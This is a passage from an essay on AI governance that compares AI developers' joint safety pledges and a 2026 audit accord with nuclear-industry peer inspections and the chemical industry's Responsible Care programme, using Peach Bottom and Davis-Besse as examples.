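The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant, stands behind this system. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why this was important. The institute had warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment of its leadership, and its top executives left soon afterwards. Peer pressure became very effective only once the plant needed the regulator's approval to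 reopen.

American reactors became more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, and by the late 1990s this happened about once a year or less. It is hard to know how much the institute contributed, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every company had joined the institute, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

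The system also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither years of peer inspections nor the regulator had caught it.

### Where the AI pledges fit

| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | AI joint pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect members | Not required | Yes, including rivals' staff | Only under the 2026 accord, and each company picks its auditor |
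| Other members see the results | No | Yes | Not required |
| Poor performance costs money | Rarely | Yes, through insurance | No |
| A regulator can shut a member down | Not for breaking the pledge | Yes, if the plant is unsafe | No |
| One member's disaster hurts the rest | Yes | Yes, severely | Probably |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Hardly at all | Intensely |

The 2023 and 2024 pledges closely resemble the early Responsible Care programme. Companies reported on themselves, nobody could penalise them, and Mistral could stay on the Seoul list for two years without publishing a framework. The 2026 accord borrows the idea of outside inspection from the stronger nuclear model but leaves out the features that made those inspections effective.

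Laws have begun to supply one of those features. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Something similar happened at Peach Bottom, where a voluntary system worked much better once a government could act.

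AI developers would find it hardest to copy the nuclear companies' openness with one another. Most of those companies were regional monopolies in 1979, so an engineer from a plant in Georgia could inspect one in Ohio without learning anything that would help win customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI compete, and lawyers at both companies would worry about antitrust law.

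The accord's signers could get some of the same benefit if their auditors all used one written test for safeguards and sent every signer's results to all six boards. Google's directors, for example, would then know if their company had come last.
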